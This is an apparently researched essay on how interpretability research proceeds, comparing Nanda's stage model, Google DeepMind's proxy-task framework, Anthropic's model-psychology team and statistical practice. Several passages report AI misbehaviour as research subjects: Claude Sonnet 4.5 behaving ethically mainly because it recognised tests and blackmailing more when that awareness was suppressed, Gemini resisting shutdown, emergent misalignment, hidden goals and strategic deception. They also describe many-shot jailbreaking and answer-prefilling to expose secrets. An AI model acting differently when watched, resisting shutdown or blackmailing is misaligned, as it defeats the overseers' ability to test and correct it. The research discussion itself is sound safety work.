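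Galileo's story supports asking questions that have no obvious use, but it provides little evidence about persisting without results. He first heard of the spyglass in June 1609 and was sketching the moon through his own before the end of the year. He found something new soon after he began observing the sky, so a two-week limit on observing might not have stopped him.

The DeepMind team had anticipated much of this in an appendix. They concede that basic science may have heavier tails, with a few results worth far more than all the rest, and that aggressive time-boxing may miss some of them. They disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, though they agree that part of the field should do it. But they think most researchers already find such work the most appealing, and that many persist too long with unproductive ideas.

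The appendix also makes the rule less strict. A researcher can treat the two-week limit as a check-in and choose to continue if she still has ideas or sees signs of progress. She can also drop one approach to a hard problem after two weeks and try another. Read this way, the limit allows years of work on a deep question. It rules out continuing without deciding to, which few defenders of curiosity-driven research would recommend.

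The team makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic, which explores more freely. One project, led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey, began with a vague question about what the "Assistant", the character a chat model plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the main direction along which the activations varied seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This led to testable questions, such as whether holding the model at the Assistant end would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules.

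A strict two-week time-box with one two-week extension might have stopped this project after four weeks. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can relax the rule because it has excellent research taste and is among the first to see inside new models, where there is usually something to find. Most of the team's readers have neither advantage. If so, the rule is partly a substitute for good judgement, and researchers should follow it less as their judgement improves.

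*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also supports patience. It argues that all major innovations in AI derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and one of its examples is the field's long study of attention. This example shows that sustained effort by many people can pay off, but not that each researcher should have persisted when stuck, because a field can study a subject for years through short projects.

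In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to the test at the end of the time-box. If interpretability methods must beat simpler ones on a measurable task, researchers will keep the work that passes, whether or not it produced any understanding. However, the DeepMind team accepts more kinds of test than this suggests, including predicting the effect of a change to the model. A researcher with a real insight should often be able to make such a prediction, but perhaps not within two weeks.

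### What would decide between them

The decision depends largely on how much a researcher can learn from two weeks without any sign of a good result. Suppose 30% of research directions contain a good result, and the researcher can't tell in advance which ones do. In one area, two weeks of work on a good direction has a 50% chance of producing the first sign of that result. In another area, the chance is only 10%.

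| | Signs come quickly (50%) | Signs come slowly (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new direction is good | 30% | 30% |
| The same after two weeks without a sign | 18% | 28% |
| The same after four weeks without a sign | 10% | 26% |

Where signs of progress come quickly, a researcher who has seen none after two weeks should usually switch directions, because her current one has about a 9% chance of producing a sign in the next two weeks and a new one has a 15% chance. Where signs come slowly, the chances are 2.8% and 3%, so losing one working day to the switch would cancel the benefit. Google DeepMind allows for this by recommending longer time-boxes where feedback is inherently slow, as in designing new model architectures.

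The other question is how much the rare successes are worth. A researcher who tries a new direction every two weeks, each with a 15% chance of a result worth 1 unit, can expect 3.9 units a year. Another spends the year on a deep question whose answer would be worth 100 units. She does better on average if her chance of success is above 3.9%, though with a chance that low she will probably end the year with nothing. Hardly anyone could tell beforehand whether her chance was 2% or 6%, so the disagreement is hard to settle by argument.

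Evidence from other sciences offers limited help. *Exploit or Explore?* studied how structural biology labs divided their resources among projects. In its simulations, the labs would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they had not explored. This supports spending some effort on uncertain projects to learn which are promising, as both sides recommend. The study doesn't show how long to stay with a project that has produced no results.

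A large interpretability group could test this directly. It could pick a random fifth of the projects that fail their two-week check, continue them for another two months, and record the results. The DeepMind team would be right about persistence if almost none of these projects produced anything, but the limit would be too short if one or two produced the group's best work of the year. Even comparing a list of abandoned directions with what other researchers later found in them would give better evidence than either side has now.

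## Where do projects stall?

Junior researchers often get stuck early in a project, and Nanda thinks the usual cause is a mistake about which stage they are in. They are still exploring, which researchers often do without a plan, but they believe they are testing hypotheses. They therefore expect a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither.

### How the diagnosis changes the next step

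A researcher might want to know what changes inside a chat model when its user seems to be a child, but by the third day have a few plots and no hypothesis.

A researcher who thinks she should be testing something by now may decide she has failed and drop the problem. Or she may settle on the first hypothesis she thinks of, such as that the model has a "child" direction, and spend two weeks on labelled conversations to prove it.

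A researcher who realises that she is exploring will ask what could teach her the most in the next hour. She could ask the model the same 30 questions twice, once posing as an adult and once as a child, and compare the replies. She might find that the model still answers the child's questions about medicines but leaves out the doses, which would give her something odd to look into.

A researcher can tell which stage she is in by asking whether she has a testable hypothesis yet. She may explore for too long, and still be making plots a week after she could have tested her idea.

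The diagnosis is Nanda's opinion, based on supervising junior researchers. It is also comforting, which is a reason to treat it with some care. Having no plan is normal only while the researcher is learning, and someone who has learned nothing for days is stuck, whatever she calls the stage. Nanda himself attributes not knowing what to try next largely to a lack of skill, which the exploration toolkit is meant to provide.

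### Other ways to stall

Nanda mentions several more stalls in his advice on each stage. The remedies in this table are his, but he doesn't always describe a sign of the stall, so some of the signs are inferred from the remedy. The last column gives the risk of overdoing the remedy.

| Stage | Stall | Sign | Remedy | Risk of overdoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Waiting for the best project | Weeks of reading and comparing, and no experiments | Pick something and see what happens | Months on a question that doesn't matter |
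| Exploration | Chasing one anomaly | She can't say why it matters to the project | Stop every hour or two to check for progress | Dropping the clue that would have explained everything |
| Exploration | Spreading too thin | Many shallow results, none of them interesting | Stay with one thread | Chasing one anomaly |
| Exploration | Attachment to a first idea | Every failure gets an excuse | Treat early projects as throwaway | Never learning to get unstuck |
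| Exploration | Too much scepticism too early | Hunches die before anyone tests them | Suppose the hunch is true and work out what would follow | Building on a false belief |
| Distillation | Leaving the write-up to the end | Missing experiments turn up days before the deadline | Start a month ahead | Choosing experiments to please reviewers |

Some researchers stall before they start because they are waiting for the best project, which is easy to mistake for diligence. Nanda sees this in academics who read papers for months before writing any code. A former pure mathematician, he says he has also struggled to act before knowing the right next step. He argues for starting anyway because beginners gain far more from what they learn than from the result, so a poor choice of project does them little harm. This argument is weaker for someone choosing a year's work.

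Researchers can't always recognise a rabbit hole while they are in it. During his Othello-GPT weekend, Nanda set aside his other work to study a single neuron, which would have been a rabbit hole if it had led nowhere. He had good reason to look, because the neuron had a large effect and he had the tools to examine it straight away. Researchers have less reason to pursue an anomaly that has a tiny effect or takes a week to examine.

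An applicant to Nanda's mentoring programme stalled while trying to work out how a smaller version of Othello-GPT computes the whole board. The applicant trained many probes that turned out not to be very useful, and messy code piled up. The application gave the applicant a reason to finish something in 16 hours, so they narrowed the question to how the model computes which squares are empty. This led to a small result, a single attention head that tracks whether one square, D5, is empty. It remained unclear why the model needs that head when an earlier layer already computes this.

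The argument against getting attached to an idea is that ideas rarely work. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that most things a researcher could do are not fruitful. A beginner's first idea is therefore probably poor, however good it feels, and he tells newcomers to assume this.

Nanda rates scepticism as somewhat important in exploration and crucial in the two stages after it. During exploration, the researcher who noticed the missing doses could spend two days checking whether her 30 questions were representative before she knew whether the observation led anywhere. She would do better to assume for an hour that the observation is real and look for something else that would have to be true if it were.

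The table omits the understanding stage because Nanda's warnings about it mostly concern drawing wrong conclusions rather than getting stuck. But researchers do stall there, as in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, where promising results kept disappearing when compared with stronger baselines.

Several of the remedies contradict each other. "Stay with one thread" is good advice for someone who switches too often but bad advice for someone in a rabbit hole, who needs to move on. Nanda knows this and asks readers to follow only the advice that suits them, assuming they probably know which way they tend to err. Some of them won't, since he also says that people who lack scepticism don't notice that they lack it. A research log is a better guide. A researcher probably gives up too soon if her last ten threads each lasted an afternoon, and probably holds on too long if she has spent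 three weeks on one thread without a new finding.

### Why beginners struggle to get out

To escape a stall, a researcher has to judge what to do next, which takes a long time to learn. Nanda's ranking of skills by speed of feedback gives an idea of how long.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
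| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to continue or pivot; spotting a bad idea without doing the project |
| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

The times are his estimates, and he notes that most of the quick skills include others that take longer to learn. A beginner can learn to read a plot in an afternoon, but she needs much longer to learn to notice when a convincing plot doesn't support her claim.

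Beginners get feedback on their experiments much more often than on their choice of direction or their ideas. Suppose a beginner runs three experiments a day, decides every two weeks whether to continue in her current direction, and tries a new idea of her own every three months. In a year she decides 26 times whether to continue. If she is right 18 times, she has some evidence that her judgement is worth trusting, because someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 4% of the time. She gets 26 outcomes from her experiments in less than two weeks, but only four from her ideas in the whole year. Even if she judged all four ideas correctly, someone tossing a coin would do the same one time in 16.

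This is a generous view of the researcher's decisions, because she rarely learns whether she was right to drop a direction. Unless someone else pursues it, she won't find out what another month of work would have produced.

A stuck beginner has had the most practice at running experiments, so she will be tempted to run more. This may help if she lacks information, but not if the research problem itself is flawed. A mentor can help by pressing her to pivot, which Nanda lists among the most valuable things a mentor can provide. When he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

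His ranking puts exploring without getting stuck among the skills that researchers get feedback on within days, so the stall he sees most in junior researchers should be one of the first they outgrow. Learning when to leave a project should take longer.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2024

Experienced researchers stall too, sometimes many at once. The Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that it had made significant tactical errors and progressed much more slowly than it could have.

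The team judged new designs by how closely an autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ matched the original activation x for a given number of active components. Researchers often express this as

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The team found designs with better scores and showed that the method still worked on very large models, but it didn't know what a better score meant. A perfect score would have been welcome but was never likely, and the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable. It mainly wanted to know whether autoencoders could turn any activation into something readable. It now thinks it learned little about this in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* drew it to the method. The improving scores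 probably made the lack of progress easy to miss.

The score can be badly misleading. Korznikov and colleagues later tested four leading designs on artificial data, and three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the true features.

The other common measure, the average interpretability of the components, has a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues point out that one could build an autoencoder in which nearly every component detects a particular pair of neighbouring tokens and the few remaining components do all the reconstruction. Most of its components would be easy to describe, so its average score would be excellent, but it would explain almost nothing about the model.

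The team learned more from Smith and colleagues' test on harmful requests. It had expected a probe built on a few meaningful components to avoid relying on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary linear probe. The team trained the probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using 4,046 requests. The hardest test used 3,850 requests from different datasets.

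The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on the hardest test. A probe on the single best component couldn't fit the training requests. A probe on about 20 components could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, where the team had expected it to do best.

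Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation, to see what information the autoencoder had lost.

| Drop in the linear probe's performance | Training requests | New requests of the same kind | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

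The autoencoder seemed to lose almost nothing on familiar requests, but the original version lost over 25 times as much on unfamiliar ones. If the drop is on the same scale as the scores, it lowers the probe's score from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe would rank about one pair in 20 incorrectly instead of one in 1,000. A researcher who looked only at familiar data would have missed this drop.

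The result is hard to interpret beyond that. Smith and colleagues say they became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should do best in this comparison, since "harmful intent" may not be made of a few simple concepts. The autoencoders also helped expose a flaw in the data, a use that the comparison didn't measure. One of the components that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless requests included questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also catch such flaws.

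Work on sparse autoencoders has stalled more for some purposes than for others. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on a concept the researcher already has in mind, but are powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team holds much the same view. It blames its slow year on the lack of good proxy tasks, which it now considers essential. It made that judgement in hindsight, and nobody knows how the team would have fared in 2024 with different measures of progress.

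### Circuits without a next question

The second case began with a success. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be Mary, the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven main classes. Roughly, some heads detect that John's name occurs twice, others steer the model away from John, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. Researchers call such a set of parts and the connections between them a circuit.

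Many similar studies followed. Nanda still thinks the methods are worth learning, but says there wasn't really a next question once researchers had found the parts of a model responsible for a task. Those parts were whole attention heads or layers, which often do several jobs at once. The actual mechanism was usually messier than the first account of it, and the field lacked the tools to investigate further. By 2025 he thought finding a circuit was no longer enough, and a new study should use its circuit to reveal something deeper and less obvious about the model.

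Wang and colleagues anticipated some of this in a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, where they warn that one can find a complete set of parts without understanding what each part does. They call their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they looked where answers would be easy to find. Picking the task was a large part of the work, and they picked this one largely because it was crisp and algorithmic. The later stall may therefore have started in ideation, since researchers who choose a question because it has a clean answer may have little left to ask once they find it.

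They still listed plenty of open questions, however, including what the model's neurons contribute, whether larger models use the same circuit, and what happens on sentences that fool the model. Answering most of these would add detail to the explanation of one behaviour, which is close to what Nanda complains about. But some of their findings were more general. For example, they discovered heads that take over when researchers switch off other heads, which matters to anyone who tests a component's importance by removing it.

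They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating the right name in an extra sentence should cause errors. When they tried this, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. One of them had needed only an hour of thought to find such examples. Nanda now asks for this kind of use, but this example is modest, since they admit they could have found the trick by playing with the model for longer.

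The explanation also left out more than its list of 26 heads suggests. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers described a stricter test, which replaced the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other sentences. On average, the model's preference for the right name fell to about half its original size, and to 22% with a more demanding version of the explanation. Both figures varied enormously from sentence to sentence.

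### What other researchers remember

Nanda mostly describes stalls as a supervisor. Researchers who have written about their own describe similar events, but often blame something else.

In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, software engineer Jay Bailey describes a two-week sprint that was part of applying to work with Nanda in 2023. His teammate arrived with an idea and was always a day ahead of him. When they split up after the first week, Bailey had no clue what he was doing, struggled for a couple of days, and gave up.

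Bailey's experience fits Nanda's diagnosis well, since he was a beginner who had no plan and took that for failure. Bailey himself concluded that he wasn't suited to this kind of research. He had already accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project, where he was eventually useful by doing engineering tasks his collaborator would otherwise have had to do. He then left the field for a job with the British government's AI safety task force. A mentor in that second week might have helped him resume work, or might only have delayed a good decision to leave.

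Daniel Tan also stalled, after taking part in the training phase of Nanda's programme. In *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, from around the end of 2024, he says he spent six months trying to make progress and didn't get very far. He lists poor self-management, mediocre research taste and a lack of good mentorship, problems Nanda would recognise, but he thinks the biggest cause was motivation. He cared about a model's goals and beliefs but spent his days on methods that felt far removed from them, a problem the remedies in the table would have done little to solve.

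He also partly blames the field. Researchers couldn't agree on what a feature is or how to extract one. When he looked for the circuit behind refusals in a small Gemma model, he found almost nothing interesting. He calls it damning that the 2022 circuit was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. He and Nanda largely agree on this. He says he also took up autoencoders because they were popular, and Nanda later warned newcomers about this kind of fad. If the field was stuck, better habits would have helped him leave sooner but probably wouldn't have rescued his projects.

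Adam Newgas, an independent researcher on sabbatical, followed the advice to fail fast and was happy with the result. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) describes the projects he dropped. In one, he had read that language models add numbers using trigonometry, and he tested whether they multiply in a similar way. He moved on quickly from these failures and finished several other pieces of work in the same half-year.

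Wang and colleagues' companion post describes a stall missing from Nanda's list, in which a faulty test hides the answer. To find out which heads mattered, they replaced each head's activation with its average over similar sentences. Replacing the heads that detect a repeated name seemed to make little difference. Every sentence in the average also repeated a name, so the average still carried the information that a name was repeated. Averaging over sentences with no repeated name gave a better test. Without that change, a researcher could have spent weeks looking elsewhere for heads she had already found.

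These accounts are less independent of Nanda than they look. Bailey learned from his materials, and Daniel Tan trained in his programme. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes, warns of traps that can waste hundreds of hours, but acknowledges drawing heavily on Nanda's writing.

These accounts are also recollections, and they don't record how many projects stalled, at which stage, or what got them moving again. People explaining their own failures may also settle on a comfortable explanation. The worst stalls are probably missing. A reader of Newgas's post objected that his projects hardly counted as failures, since each had a write-up and code, and most failed projects don't get that far. The reader wanted to hear about projects that had failed earlier, including the blunders.

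## Do other practitioners divide the work in the same way?

Nanda's April 2025 model mainly guards against two mistakes: testing hypotheses before having a good question, and believing a result before trying to disprove it. Other practitioners divide the work differently, largely because they worry more about other mistakes. Nanda's own team revised the model seven months later.

### Google DeepMind's revision

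Google DeepMind's interpretability team worries most about research that is sound but makes no difference. Before its December 2025 framework, the team had spent much of a year improving sparse autoencoders by a measure that turned out to mean little. It wants its work to help things go well when AI matches people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Nobody can study AGI systems yet, so the team needs something to test on today's models.

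The team distinguishes focused projects, which start from a goal, from exploratory projects, which start from curiosity. In a focused project, the researcher begins with an account of how the work could help make advanced AI safe. She uses this account to pick a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a "North Star", and then picks a proxy task she can attempt now. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would make her believe she was closer to the goal.

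Nanda's April post also uses the term "north star", but there it means the aim of the current stage, such as gaining information, and it changes as the project progresses. The December "North Star" is a safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and it usually outlasts the project.

One of the team's examples is a project it supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. When developers fine-tune a model, it can pick up unwanted cues from the training examples. For instance, a very capable model might detect hints that it is in training. Developers can't always remove such cues, so the safety goal was to control what a model learns when the cues remain in the data. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang used training data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data.

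They went through several methods that failed and several candidate datasets. The method that worked removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations. In the simplest case, if v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This is half the change Nanda made to reverse the owner of an Othello square, and it leaves nothing along v for the model to use. One application was preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations.

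The goal and the task stayed the same while the methods and data changed. In the April model's terms, Casademunt and Juang still explored, but they were looking for a method instead of a question. They could also tell fairly easily when an attempt had failed.

Once a researcher has a task, the team suggests spending a few days on simple methods such as prompting, steering and linear probes before trying anything more elaborate. It also recommends reading the chain of thought, which is how it began investigating Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Another simple method is to write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards fancy techniques. Added complexity brings more settings to tune and more places for bugs. The team still wants new methods, but only for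 tasks where the standard ones have failed.

### An exploratory project

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team also supervised, had no task in mind when they began. They wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared its predictions for each token with those of the base model, which lacks the extra training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

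D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to token t, q(t) is the base model's probability, and the sum covers every possible next token. D is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 40% and the base model gives it 1%. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, D is about 1.18. If the two models instead gave the likeliest token 90% and 88%, D would be about 0.002, or almost 600 times smaller.

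Venhoff and Arcuschin found that large differences were rare and occurred mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model outputs "Wait" and goes back over its work. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but was bad at determining when to do it.

To test the idea, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. At each signal, a steering vector made the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Better timing should have helped much less if the extra training had mainly taught new skills.

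Venhoff and Arcuschin thought of their proxy task, building the hybrid, only after they had their insight. The team accepts this order but doesn't want the test to rest purely on interpretability concepts. It would be more impressed by a finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail than by a finding that a component seems to represent awareness of being tested.

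The team calls its histories of both projects "stylised", so the real work was probably messier.

### How this changes the April model

| | April 2025 | December 2025, exploratory projects |
|---|---|---|
| Where to explore | Any problem that looks fruitful | A setting that resembles future AI systems in important ways |
| What guides exploration | Information gained per unit time | Curiosity, for a period fixed in advance |
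| What should come out of it | A hypothesis specific enough to test | An insight that makes a difference on an objective task |

Exploration changes little. The researcher may follow her curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks until the time-box ends, usually after two weeks. The new conditions apply to where she starts and what she must show at the end. They fix a weakness in the April rule, under which an hour spent learning something trivial could count as much as one spent learning something important.

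The condition on where to start is stricter than it sounds. The team recommends studying reasoning models, real cases of worrying behaviour, or whether models have goals and beliefs. It leaves out toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and expects anyone who studies them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task. Nanda's weekend project on Othello-GPT might not have met this condition, although the team cites the model's linear representation of the board as an example of what interpretability is good at discovering.

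A reader of the post objected to leaving out models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a worrying property. The reader argued that future systems will differ so much from current ones that these artificial models may be the better guide. For example, writing the start of a model's answer might expose secrets now only because current models don't recognize the technique, which researchers could check by teaching a model about it. The discussion ended in near agreement that artificial models suit tests of a specific prediction, while real ones are better for open-ended exploration.

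As a compromise, the team often recommends that less experienced researchers choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then reconsider it. The team did something similar with transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, and found the work much less productive before the team had a goal. As with the April model, the evidence is the team's own experience.

### Jack Lindsey's team

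Jack Lindsey leads Anthropic's "model psych" team and places its work on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology (*AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, 2026). The team's topics include models' personality traits, emotional reactions and ability to tell real situations from fake ones. Before Anthropic releases a model, Lindsey and other interpretability researchers also look inside it for troubling thoughts that its output wouldn't reveal.

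Google DeepMind described how Lindsey's team works after he compared his approach with theirs. By this account, his team takes an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind, including probes and steering, until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. He is wary of focusing on them too much, apparently because researchers might choose a measure before they know what is worth measuring.

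The best-known case from Lindsey's team concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on this model, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The team took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which many people had hoped would find cleaner directions for concepts like this, did no better than the vector from two prompts.

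Google DeepMind uses this project to illustrate both kinds of work. As a focused project, it starts with the goal of stopping models from acting differently when tested and leads to the task of suppressing that behaviour in Sonnet. But in the passage on Lindsey's approach, the project began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They found that the model blackmailed more. The focused account explains why the work mattered, but the other is probably closer to how it happened. If one project can fit both descriptions, a reader can't easily tell from a finished result whether a goal guided the research or was added afterwards.

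Lindsey's caution also makes sense here. His team could reasonably look for a vector that suppressed the model's awareness of tests, but not for one that produced more bad behaviour, because it wanted to measure the rate of bad behaviour. Many vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail, so the researchers had to keep exploring.

### Can a proxy task mislead?

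A measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Suppose the detector catches every lie the model admits to in its chain of thought and 10% of the others. If the model admits to 90% of the lies in the benchmark, the detector catches 91% of them. If a later model admits to only 10% of its lies, the same detector catches 19%. Researchers who worked only on the benchmark might never notice the problem, because unadmitted lies have little effect on the score.

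The team proposes to keep asking how success at the task could fail to serve the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops being useful. This should catch a detector that already fails on some of today's lies. It helps less with failures that will appear only in future models, since the task exists because nobody can test those models yet. When the available tasks are too poor, the team usually recommends waiting for better models to study.

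Yogesh worries that proxy tasks will displace understanding, partly because using a model's internals takes extra resources, and researchers who do so have to compete with people who only write prompts. He also cites a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the description may include things that aren't in the activations. If so, Yogesh argues, it may fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool.

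Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and had other researchers try to discover it. A correct prediction can also be enough, so Venhoff and Arcuschin had little need to show that their way of comparing two models was better than others. A hidden-goal test would also help with Yogesh's example, because researchers who know the goal can count how often the descriptions get it wrong.

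This doesn't fully answer the objection about cost. The team thinks interpretability in practice contributes to safety mostly through its methods, because most facts about today's models won't be directly useful for future ones. It also considers it crucial to compare methods with simpler alternatives, so many of the projects it favours would face the competition that Yogesh describes. Tests of understanding can also go wrong. In the hidden-goal study, the researchers could search the model's training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

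Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research, divides his lab's work by purpose instead. Some of it aims to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, some to help people learn from AI, and some to find out what thinking is. He considers the second purpose the most important and thinks the field does too little work on it. Google DeepMind concedes that its safety goals are less relevant to researchers who only want to understand networks, but still wants them to test their insights on objective tasks.

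### Quick checks and extended projects

John Hughes, an independent researcher, works with Ethan Perez of Anthropic on experiments with language models. They are mainly concerned with speed, because a researcher can lose weeks by writing careful code for an idea that doesn't work, or by finding a bug only after a long run.

Hughes and Perez describe two modes of research in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. In de-risk mode, researchers try to answer the most important question as fast as possible, usually in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. They can copy and paste code freely and skip most documentation. In extended project mode, they turn the notebook into properly organised code, test it, and review each other's changes. Hughes and Perez recommend switching once the idea looks feasible and the project needs a lot of computing power or several collaborators.

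Perez spends about 75% of his time in de-risk mode. He first tried many-shot jailbreaking in about 50 lines of notebook code. This technique fills the prompt with examples of a model breaking its rules to get the target model to do the same. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar distinction between "individual sprint mode" and "standard mode".

In a comment below the guide, Nanda wrote that not all of it applies to mechanistic interpretability. Experiments in that field are often only minutes or seconds apart, and a project may stay in de-risk mode almost the whole time.

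Tidying and reviewing code is less worthwhile when experiments are short. As a rough example, suppose this work takes three days and lowers the chance of a bug that ruins the results from 20% to 5%. On average, it saves 15% of the time needed to repeat the experiments, so it saves time overall only if repeating them would take more than 20 days. If the experiments take five minutes, it is quicker to run them again.

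This assumes somebody notices the bug. Hughes and Perez say that researchers often find bugs when they convert their notebooks into organised code, and a project that stays in notebooks misses that check. Rewriting the key experiments from scratch during distillation, as Nanda advises, partly replaces it.

Hughes and Perez's modes don't correspond to Nanda's stages. The modes concern how carefully researchers should build an experiment, while the stages have more to do with what they should be trying to learn from it. An interpretability researcher might explore a question and test her hypothesis in the same notebook, while someone who has to train large models may need organised code before she can explore anything.

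### Decomposing, describing and validating

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. If a description fails, they improve it or decompose the network differently.

Nanda's work on Othello-GPT is a small example. He treated single neurons as the model's parts and described one by the board pattern that made it fire. Later researchers tested such descriptions by switching off the neurons described.

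Sharkey and colleagues think the main danger is treating a description as a conclusion, which they say has been regrettably common in the field. Researchers often describe a component by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In one study of BERT, people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Researchers can also find plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions.

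Poor decomposition can undermine every later stage. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders lose information. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million components, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even an accurate description of those components would leave out much of what GPT-4 does.

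This sequence gives the order of steps in an analysis, but it doesn't divide up a researcher's time. During exploration, a researcher might pick a neuron, guess what it does and check the guess, all within an hour. But finding a better way to decompose networks has occupied many people for years, and each project on it has its own ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Some projects skip decomposition. For example, a researcher who trains a probe to find the topic of a prompt starts with a concept and looks for where the model represents it. Sharkey and colleagues treat this approach separately.

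Nanda, Lindsey and Bau are among the paper's many authors, though the paper doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views. They can accept this sequence and still disagree about how to spend a month of research. The paper also anticipates some of Google DeepMind's framework. Its most demanding way to validate a hypothesis is to use it to beat other methods on a real task that the researchers didn't pick to suit themselves.

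### What statisticians already knew

In the 1970s, John Tukey made famous the distinction statisticians draw between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. Exploratory analysis means looking through data for patterns that might be interesting, while confirmatory analysis means testing a question chosen beforehand. The danger is in presenting an exploratory finding as a confirmed one. An analyst who checks enough patterns in pure noise will find some that look real, as in the dead salmon study. If she tests one of those patterns on new data at the usual 5% threshold, it has only a 5% chance of passing again.

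Peng (2018), in *Divergent and Convergent Phases of Data Analysis*, splits the work further, into four phases that alternately widen and narrow the possibilities. The analyst first explores the data, perhaps making thousands of plots, and then settles on a precise problem. Next she builds and checks various statistical models, and finally she chooses which results to present and what story to tell with them.

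Peng's phases are close to Nanda's stages. His exploration and model-building phases resemble Nanda's exploration and understanding stages, and his final phase resembles distillation. Peng has no equivalent of ideation, because his analyst begins when a dataset "lands in your lap". He also makes choosing the problem a separate phase after exploration, whereas Nanda treats it as the end of exploration. Peng thinks this choice is hard and that analysts tend to dislike it, and he can't recall seeing a course that covers it.

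Peng also noticed, years before Nanda's post, that people often think they are in one phase when they are in another. The mistakes he describes make analysts too confident. Some jump from a few quick plots to a conclusion such as "X causes Y". Others find something unexpected late in the analysis and pretend it was their question all along. Nanda's junior researchers are not confident enough, because they mistake exploration for a failure to test hypotheses.

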